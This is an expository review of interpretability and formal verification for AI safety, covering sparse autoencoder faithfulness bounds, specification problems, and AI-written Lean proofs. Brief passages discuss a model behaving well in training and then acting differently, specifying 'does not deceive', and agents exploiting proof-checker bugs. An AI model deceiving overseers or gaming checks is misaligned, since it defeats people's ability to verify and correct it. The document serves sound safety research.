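Single units in a language model are often hard to interpret because each responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network whose units are easier to label. A sparse autoencoder takes the list of numbers h that the model holds at one position in the text, and computes

features = ReLU(Wh + b)

reconstruction = V · features + c.

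For GPT-2, h contains 768 numbers and there are 24,576 features. Training makes the reconstruction close to h while keeping only a few features active (nonzero) at any position. Another language model then labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it. A transcoder has the same form, but it imitates one of the model's layers that process each position separately, using that layer's input to approximate its output.

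Both networks are surrogates, so the features people read belong to them rather than to the model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) examined how rewording a text affects the stability of these features. They replaced one word with a synonym, replaced all the content words before a chosen word, or had a language model rewrite the sentence. They recorded the model's internal numbers for each version, enclosed these numbers in a box, and searched the box for the point that changed the 20 strongest features most.

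The table shows the overlap between the two sets of 20 features, averaged over the layers. Overlap is the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both sets. For example, if 10 of the 20 features stay the same, the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33.

| Model and surrogate | One synonym | All content words | Rewritten sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
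| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

One example was a sentence asking how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment. Four of the eight strongest features at the word "culture" concerned biology, and all four disappeared at a point in the box. A safety system that looked for such features could then miss a dangerous request. But this point, like those used for the table, is a list of numbers that may not correspond to any sentence, so real rewordings may change the features less.

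Stable features would not be enough either, because a badly made autoencoder could have the same harmless features active for every text, giving a perfect overlap but no information about the model. Ladner and Althoff therefore also bounded the gap between the surrogate and the part of the model it stands in for. Like Hadad and colleagues, they treated the two as one network that outputs their difference. An attack finds a point in the box with a large difference, which gives a lower bound on the gap, and the verifier CORA proves an upper bound.

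The median upper limit for the autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2 was below 1 for every number in the list. Ladner and Althoff note that adversarial inputs change the model's own numbers by similar amounts. The gap was larger in later layers, and they think its size there arguably rules out meaningful interpretation. Loose bounds can't be the only cause, because the differences found by attacks grew too. These results also depend on CORA, which made mistakes in the 2025 competition. Ladner and Althoff used Lean to check the steps they added to CORA, but not CORA itself.

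### Training the surrogate to be verifiable

Ladner and Althoff then trained the autoencoder at layer 6 of GPT-2 a little further, with a penalty on the size of the set of possible errors over each box. This reduced the certified limit by about 90%. The average number of active features also fell by 81%, from 74 to 14, although the additional training didn't reward sparsity directly. People have less to read when fewer features are active, so training for a verifier may have made the result easier for people too, as with the sparse networks of Xiao and colleagues. Ladner and Althoff didn't test this with readers.

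The gap is still large. With the default settings, half of the test sentences had a certified limit above 50, and a quarter had one above 870. A typical box extended less than 1 in any direction from its centre, so the possible error was far larger than the variation between rewordings. The additional training made the autoencoder more reliable over wide regions but less accurate close to the original text. In a separate test with very small boxes, it raised the median limit from 11 to 30.

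Most of the top 20 features also had no guarantee of staying there. A feature is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others could reach its lowest value in the box, and only two or three met this condition. The others might still stay, since the condition is based on the worst case.

Ladner and Althoff attribute the instability to the model, whose next-token prediction changed for 21% of the rewordings that replaced one word with a synonym. If the model's computation changes, a faithful explanation should change too. They may be right, but the experiments don't distinguish this cause from the autoencoder's remaining errors.

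The guarantees cover one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff built the boxes for each layer from sampled rewordings, so they haven't shown that every rewording falls inside. To verify a whole model, they would have to prove that everything leaving one layer's box lands inside the next layer's box. At layer 6, their boxes are about five times too small for this. They propose enlarging the boxes, using more computation, or retraining the model to be more stable, but haven't yet verified a whole model.

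Even a certified limit close to zero would leave the labels unchecked. The proof concerns the numbers the surrogate outputs, whereas a label such as "mold growth and health implications" is a language model's summary of some examples. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge that a surrogate can also match the model closely without having a separate feature for something dangerous. An auditor who reads only the labels would then miss it.

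### A certificate for a copy

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) certifies much larger parts of language models, but its certificates guarantee much less. It extracts a surrogate for each transformer block (an attention layer and the layer after it) and records how closely the surrogate matches the block. A separate program can recompute the measurements and confirm that nobody has altered the files. In the experiments, each surrogate copied the original block's design and weights, so the two differed only in numerical details of how the programs did the arithmetic.

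The surrogates' accuracy is therefore unsurprising. When Andric rebuilt TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, entirely from extracted blocks, its perplexity on ten test prompts totaling 251 tokens differed from the original's by about 0.00006. The certificates cover only such recorded prompts, and a block can pass even if its output is outside the tolerance for 6% of the tokens. This is testing that others can repeat, and Andric clearly distinguishes it from formal proof.

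BlockCert does include one real theorem, which Andric proved in Lean. It combines the errors of the separate blocks into a limit for the whole model:

total error ≤ sum over all blocks of (the block's error × the amplification factors of all later blocks).

An amplification factor is the most that a block can multiply the difference between two inputs. If a block has an error of 0.01 and each of the two blocks after it can at most double a difference, the error grows to at most 0.04. Andric calculated factors between 160,000 and 600,000 for five blocks of TinyLlama. If the other blocks are similar, an error of 0.002 in the first of the 22 blocks could grow to more than 10¹⁰⁰, although the largest error Andric observed was about 2. The theorem also requires each block's error limit to hold for every possible input, but Andric measured the errors only on the prompts.

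A certificate can therefore be easy to check without helping people understand the network or guaranteeing anything about new inputs. Andric acknowledges that people would still have to work out what the extracted weights mean. A copy of a network is a perfectly faithful explanation, but it leaves people with the same unreadable numbers. The digit circuits with 29 of 31 units have nearly the same problem. A proof of faithfulness is useful only if the explanation is also much simpler than the network, which is why Gross graded explanations by the length of a proof as well as by what it guarantees.

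### The limit that verifiers set

If people can trust these explanations only after a verifier has compared them with the network, the explanations can't help prove things about networks too large for the verifier. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that the limits of verifiers also limit their method, and expect it to work on larger models as verifiers improve. But better verifiers will also be able to prove more about networks without explanations.

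The joined network makes this worse because it contains every unit of the original network plus a copy of the circuit. A verifier that can handle the joined network over some region could often prove a property such as local robustness for the original alone, so someone who wanted only that property would have no reason to find the circuit first.

The circularity is only partial, because comparing a network with its explanation can be easier than analysing the network's output. Suppose a layer's output ranges from 0 to 100 over some region, and a surrogate's output never differs from it by more than 1. A verifier that bounds each output separately can prove only that they differ by at most 100. A verifier that tracks how both outputs depend on the input can cancel most of the variation and prove a much smaller limit. Ladner and Althoff's method does this by subtracting the linear parts of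 the two outputs before computing the bound. More of the variation cancels when the surrogate is more faithful.

People can also reuse one comparison for many properties, as with Hara and Watanabe's formulas. This would help most if the surrogate is valid over a wide region, whereas each of Hadad and colleagues' circuits covers only the surroundings of three images. Comparing one layer at a time keeps each proof small, but BlockCert shows that the bounds can quickly become useless when combined.

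Another way around the problem is to make the comparison without a general verifier. Bassan and colleagues' reduced networks are sound because of how they are built. The proofs about the largest number relied on a theorem about one network design. These proofs are the best evidence that explanations can extend what people can verify, but they cover only one-layer networks, and each kind of network needs its own theorem.

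The circularity applies only to proofs that a property holds. A counterexample is valid even if the explanation that led to it is wrong. Gao and colleagues, for instance, didn't have to prove that their bracket circuit was faithful before using it to find the model's failures on long lists.

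## Properties that cannot be stated without looking inside

A fast verifier doesn't help if nobody can write down the property to be checked. Katz and colleagues could state the aircraft properties because every input was a distance, an angle or a speed. A network that drives a car from camera images instead receives thousands of numbers for brightness and colour, and nobody knows how to write "brake when there is a pedestrian ahead" as a condition on those numbers.

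### From words to pixels

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, asked what the specification could be for the part of a car that tells people from other objects. They thought specifications for learned components were hard to write, and for some tasks perhaps impossible. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, use stop signs to explain the difficulty. A specification would have to describe, in pixels, every position, shape and angle that a stop sign can have in an image. Anyone who could write such a specification could turn it into a program that detects stop signs, without training a network.

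Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the whole car instead of the learned part, for example by requiring the car to keep a minimum distance from every object while it is moving. This property refers to positions on the road rather than pixels, so the proof still has to relate camera images to those positions. Engineers often divide such a system into an observer, which estimates where things are, and a controller, which acts on the estimates. They assume that the observer's errors stay within some limit and prove that the controller is safe under that assumption. The proof doesn't show that the assumption holds on real roads. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) proposes measuring how well such assumptions hold in the deployed system, which adds statistical evidence to the proof.

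Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, examine the translation between human quantities and network inputs. They divide the proof into three parts:

1. If the controller meets a requirement stated in real-world units, the whole system is safe.
2. If a network meets a matching condition on its raw inputs and outputs, the controller meets that requirement.
3. The trained network meets the condition.

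Proof assistants, which help people write machine-checked arguments, are good at the first part, and network verifiers are good at the third. Neither suits the second, and Daggitt and colleagues call the lack of a practical method for it the "embedding gap".

Their example is a simulated car on a straight road six metres wide, in a changing side wind. Its sensor measures the distance from the centre of the road, with an error of up to 0.25 metres. Let x be the current reading, y the previous one, and v the change in sideways velocity that the network recommends. The car stays on the road if, whenever x and y are both between −3.25 and 3.25,

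−1.25 < v + 2x − y < 1.25.

The network doesn't receive metres, however. Another piece of code first rescales readings from the range −4 to 4 to the range 0 to 1, so x = 8x₀ − 4 and y = 8x₁ − 4, where x₀ and x₁ are the network's inputs. Substituting these gives

2.75 < v + 16x₀ − 8x₁ < 5.25,

for x₀ and x₁ between 0.09375 and 0.90625. An engineer can judge the first condition but would struggle to see what the second is for. The Vehicle tool derives the second from the first and gives it to Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. It then passes the result to a proof assistant, where Daggitt and colleagues had already proved the first part.

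This works because a simple formula connects metres to the network's inputs. There is no such formula for pedestrians, and Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not easily apply to vision or language.

### A second network as the definition

Xie and colleagues let another network define the concept. They train a network g to detect stop signs and use it to state the property for the driving network f:

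if g(image) = "yes", then f(image) = "decelerate".

The verifier treats the two networks as one set of constraints on the same image and searches for an image that makes g output "yes" while f does something else. Xie and colleagues adapted Marabou to do this without substantially changing its core.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on tiny networks that classify traffic signs and handwritten digits, rather than on a driving network. The simplest property required the classifier to name a sign whenever the detector for that sign output "yes". For this property, the traffic-sign classifiers had three hidden layers of 12 units, the detectors had three of 5, and the images were only 16 pixels wide. The verifier proved the property for every traffic-sign network. For the digits, it found a counterexample in every run except one, which reached the half-hour limit. Xie and colleagues believe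 the low resolution of the traffic-sign images explains the difference.

A property of this form also holds if the detector never returns "yes", just as some properties that Kresse and colleagues proved held only because no input met their conditions. So people need to know how well the detector works before they can interpret the proof.

A specification network can also describe which images a property should cover. Xie and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, usually badly if the image is of an unfamiliar kind. They required digit classifiers to be confident about every image that the autoencoder could reconstruct well. The classifiers failed this requirement, but the counterexamples shown in the paper look like digits. Without the autoencoder, the counterexamples were often random noise, and none resembled a real digit. Engineers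 can learn more from a failure on a plausible digit, which helps with debugging.

Suppose a verifier has proved that a car brakes whenever a pedestrian detector answers "yes". The table shows what this guarantees.

| In front of the car | Detector's answer | What the proof guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian | Yes | The car brakes |
| A pedestrian | No | Nothing |
| No pedestrian | Yes | The car brakes unnecessarily |
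| No pedestrian | No | Nothing |

If the detector misses people in dark clothes at night, the car may hit them without violating the property. The proof is still valid, but it does not cover those people. The detector can also cause false alarms. If it mistakes a lamp post for a person and the car rightly drives on, the verifier may report this as a counterexample.

The two networks may also fail on the same inputs. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training the detector on different data, and preferably giving it a different design. They suggest that regulators could supply reference detectors. But if a detector is good enough to define "pedestrian", engineers could install it in the car and have it apply the brakes directly. They would have the same guarantee without proving anything about the driving network.

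### Concepts read from inside the network

*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) states properties about what a network represents internally. For example, when an image classifier answers "truck", its internal representation should indicate wheels more strongly than ears. Nobody could check this from the label alone. A network that meets the requirement is more likely to have chosen the label for a good reason.

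Mangal and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns an image or a piece of text into a vector of 512 numbers, and training makes the vectors for an image and its caption point in similar directions. To find a direction for "metallic", they averaged CLIP's vectors for captions such as "a photo of a metallic object".

The classifier Mangal and colleagues examined, a ResNet18, also turns each image into 512 numbers, and a single linear layer (the "head") uses them to choose one of ten labels. These numbers don't mean the same as CLIP's, so they trained a linear translation, z = Mw + d, to predict CLIP's numbers for an image from the classifier's numbers w. The strength of a concept is how closely z points in that concept's direction.

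To check these readings, they used a dataset that lists which of 18 attributes each image has. This gave them 522 comparisons that should hold, such as "wheels over wings" for trucks. For trucks and cars, most comparisons held on nearly all test images, although those involving text on trucks held on fewer. They tried to prove only comparisons that held for more than 95% of the training images.

The proofs took at most a few seconds each because the head and the translation are linear, and comparing two concepts for the same z requires only weighted sums. The solver did not have to analyse the many layers that turn pixels into w. Instead, Mangal and colleagues recorded the lowest and highest value of each of the 512 numbers among images labelled "truck", and had the solver search the box defined by those ranges.

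This shortcut limits what they proved. The box may contain combinations of numbers that no image produces, so a violation inside it may not correspond to any real photograph. A new photograph of a truck may also fall outside the box. Using smaller boxes, each for images that the network handles similarly, reduced the violations. Three of these boxes had no violations, but each contained only a single point. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, much like local robustness.

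Mangal and colleagues also state that their proofs are sound only relative to the concept readings. One test image showed a plane that the classifier mistook for a ship. CLIP recognised the plane in the original image, but when they translated the classifier's numbers into CLIP's, the result was "ship". They cite this as evidence that the translation is imperfect. It may also mean that the translation correctly conveyed the classifier's mistake. In that case, the translation would help explain why the classifier answered "ship", but it wouldn't help guarantee that the classifier notices planes.

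Other concept detectors make errors that would undermine such proofs. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) covers networks trained to identify concepts and then base their answers on them. When researchers masked the part of an image that contained a concept, the networks still output certain values for it, so they must have been using something else in the picture. If a "wheels" detector actually responds to roads, a solver could prove that every "truck" answer comes with a strong "wheels" reading even though the classifier might not depend on wheels. Features extracted from language models carry a similar risk, since they can change when someone rewords a text.

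### What "does not deceive" would mean

The gap is wider for language models. Whether a model is deceiving somebody depends on its beliefs and goals, because it can mislead people with true answers and give false ones by mistake. A list of forbidden outputs therefore can't define deception. Someone first has to say what would count as a belief or a goal inside the network.

In *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment* (2020), Filan wants developers to determine, before deploying a system, whether it is capable of causing human extinction and whether it might try. He argues that training in simulated situations can't answer these questions. For example, no training program in 2020 could have shown a system the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored. A system could behave well until it saw those factors and then act differently.

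Filan therefore pairs mechanistic transparency with a theory of what to look for, covering what agents are like and which facts about their structure could make them behave badly. The theory would have to define terms such as "belief" and "preference" using facts that people can establish before the system runs. Filan rejects defining an agent as a system whose behaviour is best predicted by assuming that it pursues a goal, because that definition depends on the observer and on watching the system act. A verifier would also need a structural definition, since it works from the weights. Filan acknowledges that "belief" and "optimisation" may not have satisfactory definitions of this kind, and that extracting the necessary information from a network may take too much computation.

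Shah agreed that research on understanding networks was useful, but doubted that developers would often catch dangerous systems this way. His main objection was cost. He estimated that researchers had spent about ten person-years understanding one image classifier. At $250,000 per person-year, this comes to $2.5 million, about 50,000 times the roughly $50 it cost to train such a classifier. He expected the work to grow at least in proportion to the size of the network, and to become even harder once AI systems used concepts that people don't have.

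Filan replied that later efforts would take less work because researchers had learned what to look for, and that planning might involve tidier algorithms than recognising images. He added that if a description of one part of a network was slightly wrong, developers could retrain that part to fit the description. Shah answered that they could also replace the part with the description, but he suspected that this would work poorly because any simple description may leave out something important.

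Later evidence supports Shah's concern about the resources required. Gao and colleagues' sparse transformers have readable circuits but need far more computation than ordinary models of the same ability. This evidence doesn't settle whether full understanding is possible. Shah also saw uses for partial understanding. For example, researchers could train a small system that they expect to be deceptive, then examine its workings to show that the deception isn't just an odd bug. This would be good evidence of a danger, but it wouldn't prove that other systems are safe.

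### Proving things about consequences instead

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components for a guarantee about an AI system's effects on the world. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof or a limit on the probability of harm.

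People need to understand the world model because they have to judge whether it is correct, but the AI system can remain uninterpretable. Dalrymple and colleagues say the world model should ideally be interpretable, and that experts or monitoring programs should be able to check its assumptions. For a self-driving car, the model would describe the other road users, the weather and the car's own parts. If the car detects that an assumption no longer holds, a simpler backup system takes over.

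This moves the specification problem but doesn't solve it. To require that a chatbot never give harmful advice, people would need a very detailed model of how advice affects those who follow it. They could instead require that it never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that verifying this would take a reliable way to extract beliefs, which is difficult for an opaque model. One of their proposed ways to write specifications uses neural networks to connect human concepts to physical states, and it would have the same weakness as the pedestrian detector.

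The world model may also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation: if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With an ε of 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this is only about 37%. They reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if AI systems can plan well enough to be dangerous, it must be possible to build sufficiently accurate world models. This second argument is weaker, because a dangerous system needs only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do. The system's own model of the world might also be as unreadable as the rest of it.

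*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes replacing the network with proof-carrying code, which is ordinary software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. AI would discover useful algorithms, people would deploy them in this form, and secure hardware would run nothing else. Tegmark and Omohundro think the inner workings of language models are too messy to verify easily.

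They suggest that a language model could write the code directly, or that mechanistic interpretability could extract it from a trained network. MIPS, a later method by Michaud and colleagues, is a step toward the second option. Here, understanding the network helps produce the code, but nobody needs that understanding to trust the result. AI may write the code and the proof, but not the program that checks the proof. One such checker has only 300 lines, so people can inspect it themselves.

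Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect the replacement to perform worse, because they attribute the power of neural networks to how well they learn rather than how they run. The conversions tried so far don't generally support this. Decision trees did much worse than the networks they replaced on the harder movement tasks, and MIPS often failed even on simple tasks.

They also argue that this is the only path to controllable AI. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI system may find it. This is right for a fully specified computer, but a true property may have only proofs that are too long to find or check. The argument also covers only the mathematical description of the computer, and an attacker might exploit something that the description leaves out.

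### The objection from the physical world

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that formal verification works on fully specified systems of rules and symbols, and that the physical world is not such a system. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of such rules. Even if they did, it would be hard to get accurate enough data about starting conditions to prove strong guarantees. Engineers have known about these limits for decades, and Dickson finds it puzzling that leading advocates of verification for AI safety have mostly dismissed them.

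Omohundro replied that he agreed with most of the specific points but drew different conclusions. He accepted that the limited use of formal methods is some evidence of serious obstacles. But he expected that within a decade, more powerful adversaries would make verification more necessary, and AI systems much better at mathematics would make it easier. In a later comment, he wrote that AI would soon make theorem proving and verified software widely available.

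According to another reply, engineers who verify computer chips often prove properties of small parts but still run randomised tests on the larger design. One proof that a circuit divides numbers correctly took 7.5 hours, even after engineers had split the problem into pieces. A chip is also far easier to verify than a city street, because engineers design chips to follow exact rules.

Dickson objects that people lack the models and measurements to prove things about, but Omohundro's reply mainly concerns how hard it is to find proofs. Better theorem provers won't show which molecules are poisonous. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to predict toxicity, which depends on facts about human cells that physics alone can't supply.

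In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection about biology, saying one proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but doesn't think it can replace work on AI safety or compete as an alternative to generally capable AI.

The objection is much weaker for properties of software. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that it is easy to specify that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. Engineers could specify this as a list of forbidden sequences. A synthesiser that can't make anything harmful would be harder to specify, because somebody would have to define "harmful" for sequences that nobody has studied.

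### Where the programmes stand in 2026

Proof-writing has improved more than the other parts of these programmes. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro cited a system that could prove 82.6% of the theorems in a standard collection. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was produced with the help of AI. That proof supports their forecast about theorem proving and makes verified software a more realistic goal than it was in 2023.

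Extracting algorithms from networks has advanced much less. Hara and Watanabe's proofs of equivalence cover only very small networks. No comparable result exists for a large language model, so the second route to proof-carrying code has produced only small demonstrations so far. Developers of the leading models still rely mainly on tests, which Dalrymple and colleagues consider inadequate for the most dangerous systems.

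Specifications remain the least developed part. *Attack logics, not outputs* (2026) proposes attacking concept-based properties to remove shortcuts that networks have learned, but these properties concern fairly concrete concepts, such as wheels and ears. Nobody has yet turned "does not deceive" into a condition that a verifier could check on a language model's weights, so even a perfect theorem prover could not prove that a model does not deceive.

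## AI-written proofs: trust from checking rather than understanding

In autumn 2026, mathematicians accepted several AI-written proofs before they understood them. Mathematical statements are exact, so these proofs are the cleanest test so far of the claim that stronger verification reduces the need for transparency.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written papers, including one that proves the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to get even slightly closer to the best solution than a standard method does. A day later, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs so far. He was still fairly sure that the Unique Games proof was correct, because it came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

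### How Lean checks a proof

Leonardo de Moura developed the first version of Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove code correct, according to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow. Lean checks proofs much as a compiler checks type signatures. A theorem is a type, and a proof is an expression of that type. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

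Suppose h is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B, and a is a proof of A. Lean works out that h applied to a has type B, and accepts it as a proof of B. If c proves something other than A, Lean rejects h applied to c, just as a compiler rejects a program that passes a number to a function that takes text. A long proof is an enormous expression made of such steps.

A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. Everything else can be unreliable, including the search tools and language models that produce the proof, because the kernel rejects any step the rules don't allow. The reason for taking a step makes no difference to this check. Authors can leave gaps in a proof or add their own assumptions, but a single command lists every assumption a theorem depends on.

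This makes the kernel the part that people have to trust, and it has had bugs. Aaronson notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that some of them allowed proofs of 0 = 1. Breitner recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that serious bugs were rare for years, until AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the requested proof, but Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless told to.

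Lean's developers recommended running several independently written checkers, since they are unlikely to share the same bug. Breitner later wrote a checker, con-leche, which comes with a proof that it never accepts a false statement.

The largest test of this system was Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which would take a person 200 days to read at one line per second without a break. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported on the day of the release that all 175,187 files compiled and that con-leche and another independent checker, which took 28 minutes, accepted the whole proof.

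The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof. They had confirmed that the formal statement was right, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several checkers accepted the proof. The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof, which malicious code in the original files couldn't affect.

### Accepting a theorem before understanding its proof

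The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture concerns polynomials whose variables are each 0 or 1 and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. A variable's influence measures how much the value tends to change when that variable flips. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured in 2009 that if such a polynomial has degree d and its value varies enough, some variable has an influence of at least 1 divided by a fixed power of d. The conjectured bound does not depend on the number of variables.

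They wanted this result because it limits what quantum computers can do. If a quantum algorithm reads its input T times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can repeatedly read the most influential remaining bit until the answer is nearly settled. So for yes-or-no questions, the quantum computer has at most a polynomial advantage in the number of reads on most inputs.

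In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture. Its research system had found the proof with an internal Claude model. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had not yet understood the proof but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and experts had gone through it and understood it. Four of those experts had already written an exposition, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026). This case can't show that the certificate alone would have been enough, since people had both kinds of evidence.

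VP ≠ VNP is a clearer case. It is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that NP-complete problems have no fast method of solution. It compares two quantities that people can compute from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, they are

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc.

For larger grids, the determinant and the permanent are both sums of a huge number of products, but the determinant subtracts half of them. The minus signs make a shortcut possible, so computers can find determinants quickly. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that the permanent has no such shortcut, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any polynomial in the grid's width n.

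On November 23, Anthropic released a proof that the permanent needs at least

2 to the power c(log n)^(4/3)

operations, for some positive constant c. A polynomial such as nᵏ equals 2 to the power k log n (taking logarithms to base 2), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of log n. OpenAI released its own proof later that day, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

The following day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that he understood little of the techniques so far but considered the Lean versions much stronger evidence of correctness than journals normally demand. When someone asked whether the result made him more confident that P ≠ NP, he raised his estimate from 95% to 96%. He was already using the theorem as evidence about another question, which is a large part of accepting a theorem.

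Even before AI, mathematicians relied on proofs they didn't understand. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow admits he gave up on fully understanding several famous results in his own field and trusted the authors and other readers. With Lean, people can trust a program to check a proof instead of relying on other people to read it.

Checking by program has the better record so far. As of November 20, Aaronson knew of several AI results that had to be retracted, none of which had a Lean certificate. They include three papers from OpenAI's October release, which had a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. But this record covers a short period, and few people have read the certified proofs closely.

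### What a person still has to read

The sorting function that returns an empty list takes only a few lines of Lean:

```
def badSort (l : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem badSort_ordered (l : List Nat) :
    (badSort l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The first line defines a function that takes any list of whole numbers and returns an empty one. The theorem states that no element of the output is greater than a later one. Lean accepts the proof, because an empty list has no elements that could be out of order. The theorem also has to require that the output be a rearrangement of the input. Requiring only that the two have the same length would still allow a function that returns a list of zeros. People can use a function proved to meet both requirements without reading how it sorts, unless they also care how long it takes.

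*ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) explains that people have to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, but not the intermediate results. Once the kernel has accepted the whole proof, even a bizarre intermediate result can't make the final theorem false. A longer proof therefore doesn't require more reading.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* puts this at about twenty lines for the 17-million-line Riemann proof. The main statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is ½. Without the exception for negative even numbers, the statement would be false, because the function is zero at −2.

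The exception for 1 shows why the reader should be an expert. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere and treats 1/0 as 0, so Lean's version happens to be about −0.977 there. If that value were 0, a statement without the exception would be false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers.

Bill Gasarch argues in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that mistakes in translating theorems into Lean are a greater risk than bugs in Lean. Sometimes the Lean code doesn't attempt the main theorem. This was true for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, according to the Xena post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026). One paper claims a proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

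Mickus and Petkevičius found a similar problem in a campaign to formalise faster ways of multiplying whole numbers. Five of its ten projects had complete proofs, but two of those proved only special cases with fixed constants.

AI models can't yet take over this reading. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test in which models judged whether Lean code had formalised a given claim. When Gemini 3.8 Flash answered yes, it was wrong 17.9% of the time, because the formal statement was weaker than the original. GPT-6 Sol never made this mistake, but it recognised only 52.4% of the claims that the code had formalised.

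### What mathematicians still wanted from the proofs

AI-written results often come as a paper for people and a Lean proof for the checker. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that the Lean proof can be right when the paper is wrong. They gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a wrong proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)². They asked it to write this argument in Lean. It returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A reader who saw only the wrong argument and knew that Lean had accepted the proof would have trusted the wrong argument.

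Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches in real work. In OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, one estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. But like an explanation of a neural network, the paper may not be faithful to what it explains, and checking the theorem doesn't establish that it is.

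Even a faithful paper may not help people much. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years. In messages that Aaronson published, she called the paper impossible to read without AI help and said she had asked Astra to assemble claims scattered throughout it. She worked out that the proof depends on a strange new error-correcting code with a recursive construction, which she couldn't have learned from the Lean certificate. She still suspected that there might be another proof using a more natural code.

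Mathematicians also want to know what else a proof's method can do. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that Anthropic's proof splits the problem into two cases and handles one of them by diagonalisation, an old technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. He concludes that the proof doesn't provide a technique strong enough to settle whether P = NP. He would have had much less basis for that judgement if he had known only that the theorem was true.

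Reading a proof can also lead to better ones. Soon after OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow every algorithm for 3-SAT must be, two researchers posted simpler proofs. Fortnow recommends starting with one of these in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). He had not verified the original proof but thought it was safe to assume the hypothesis was false.

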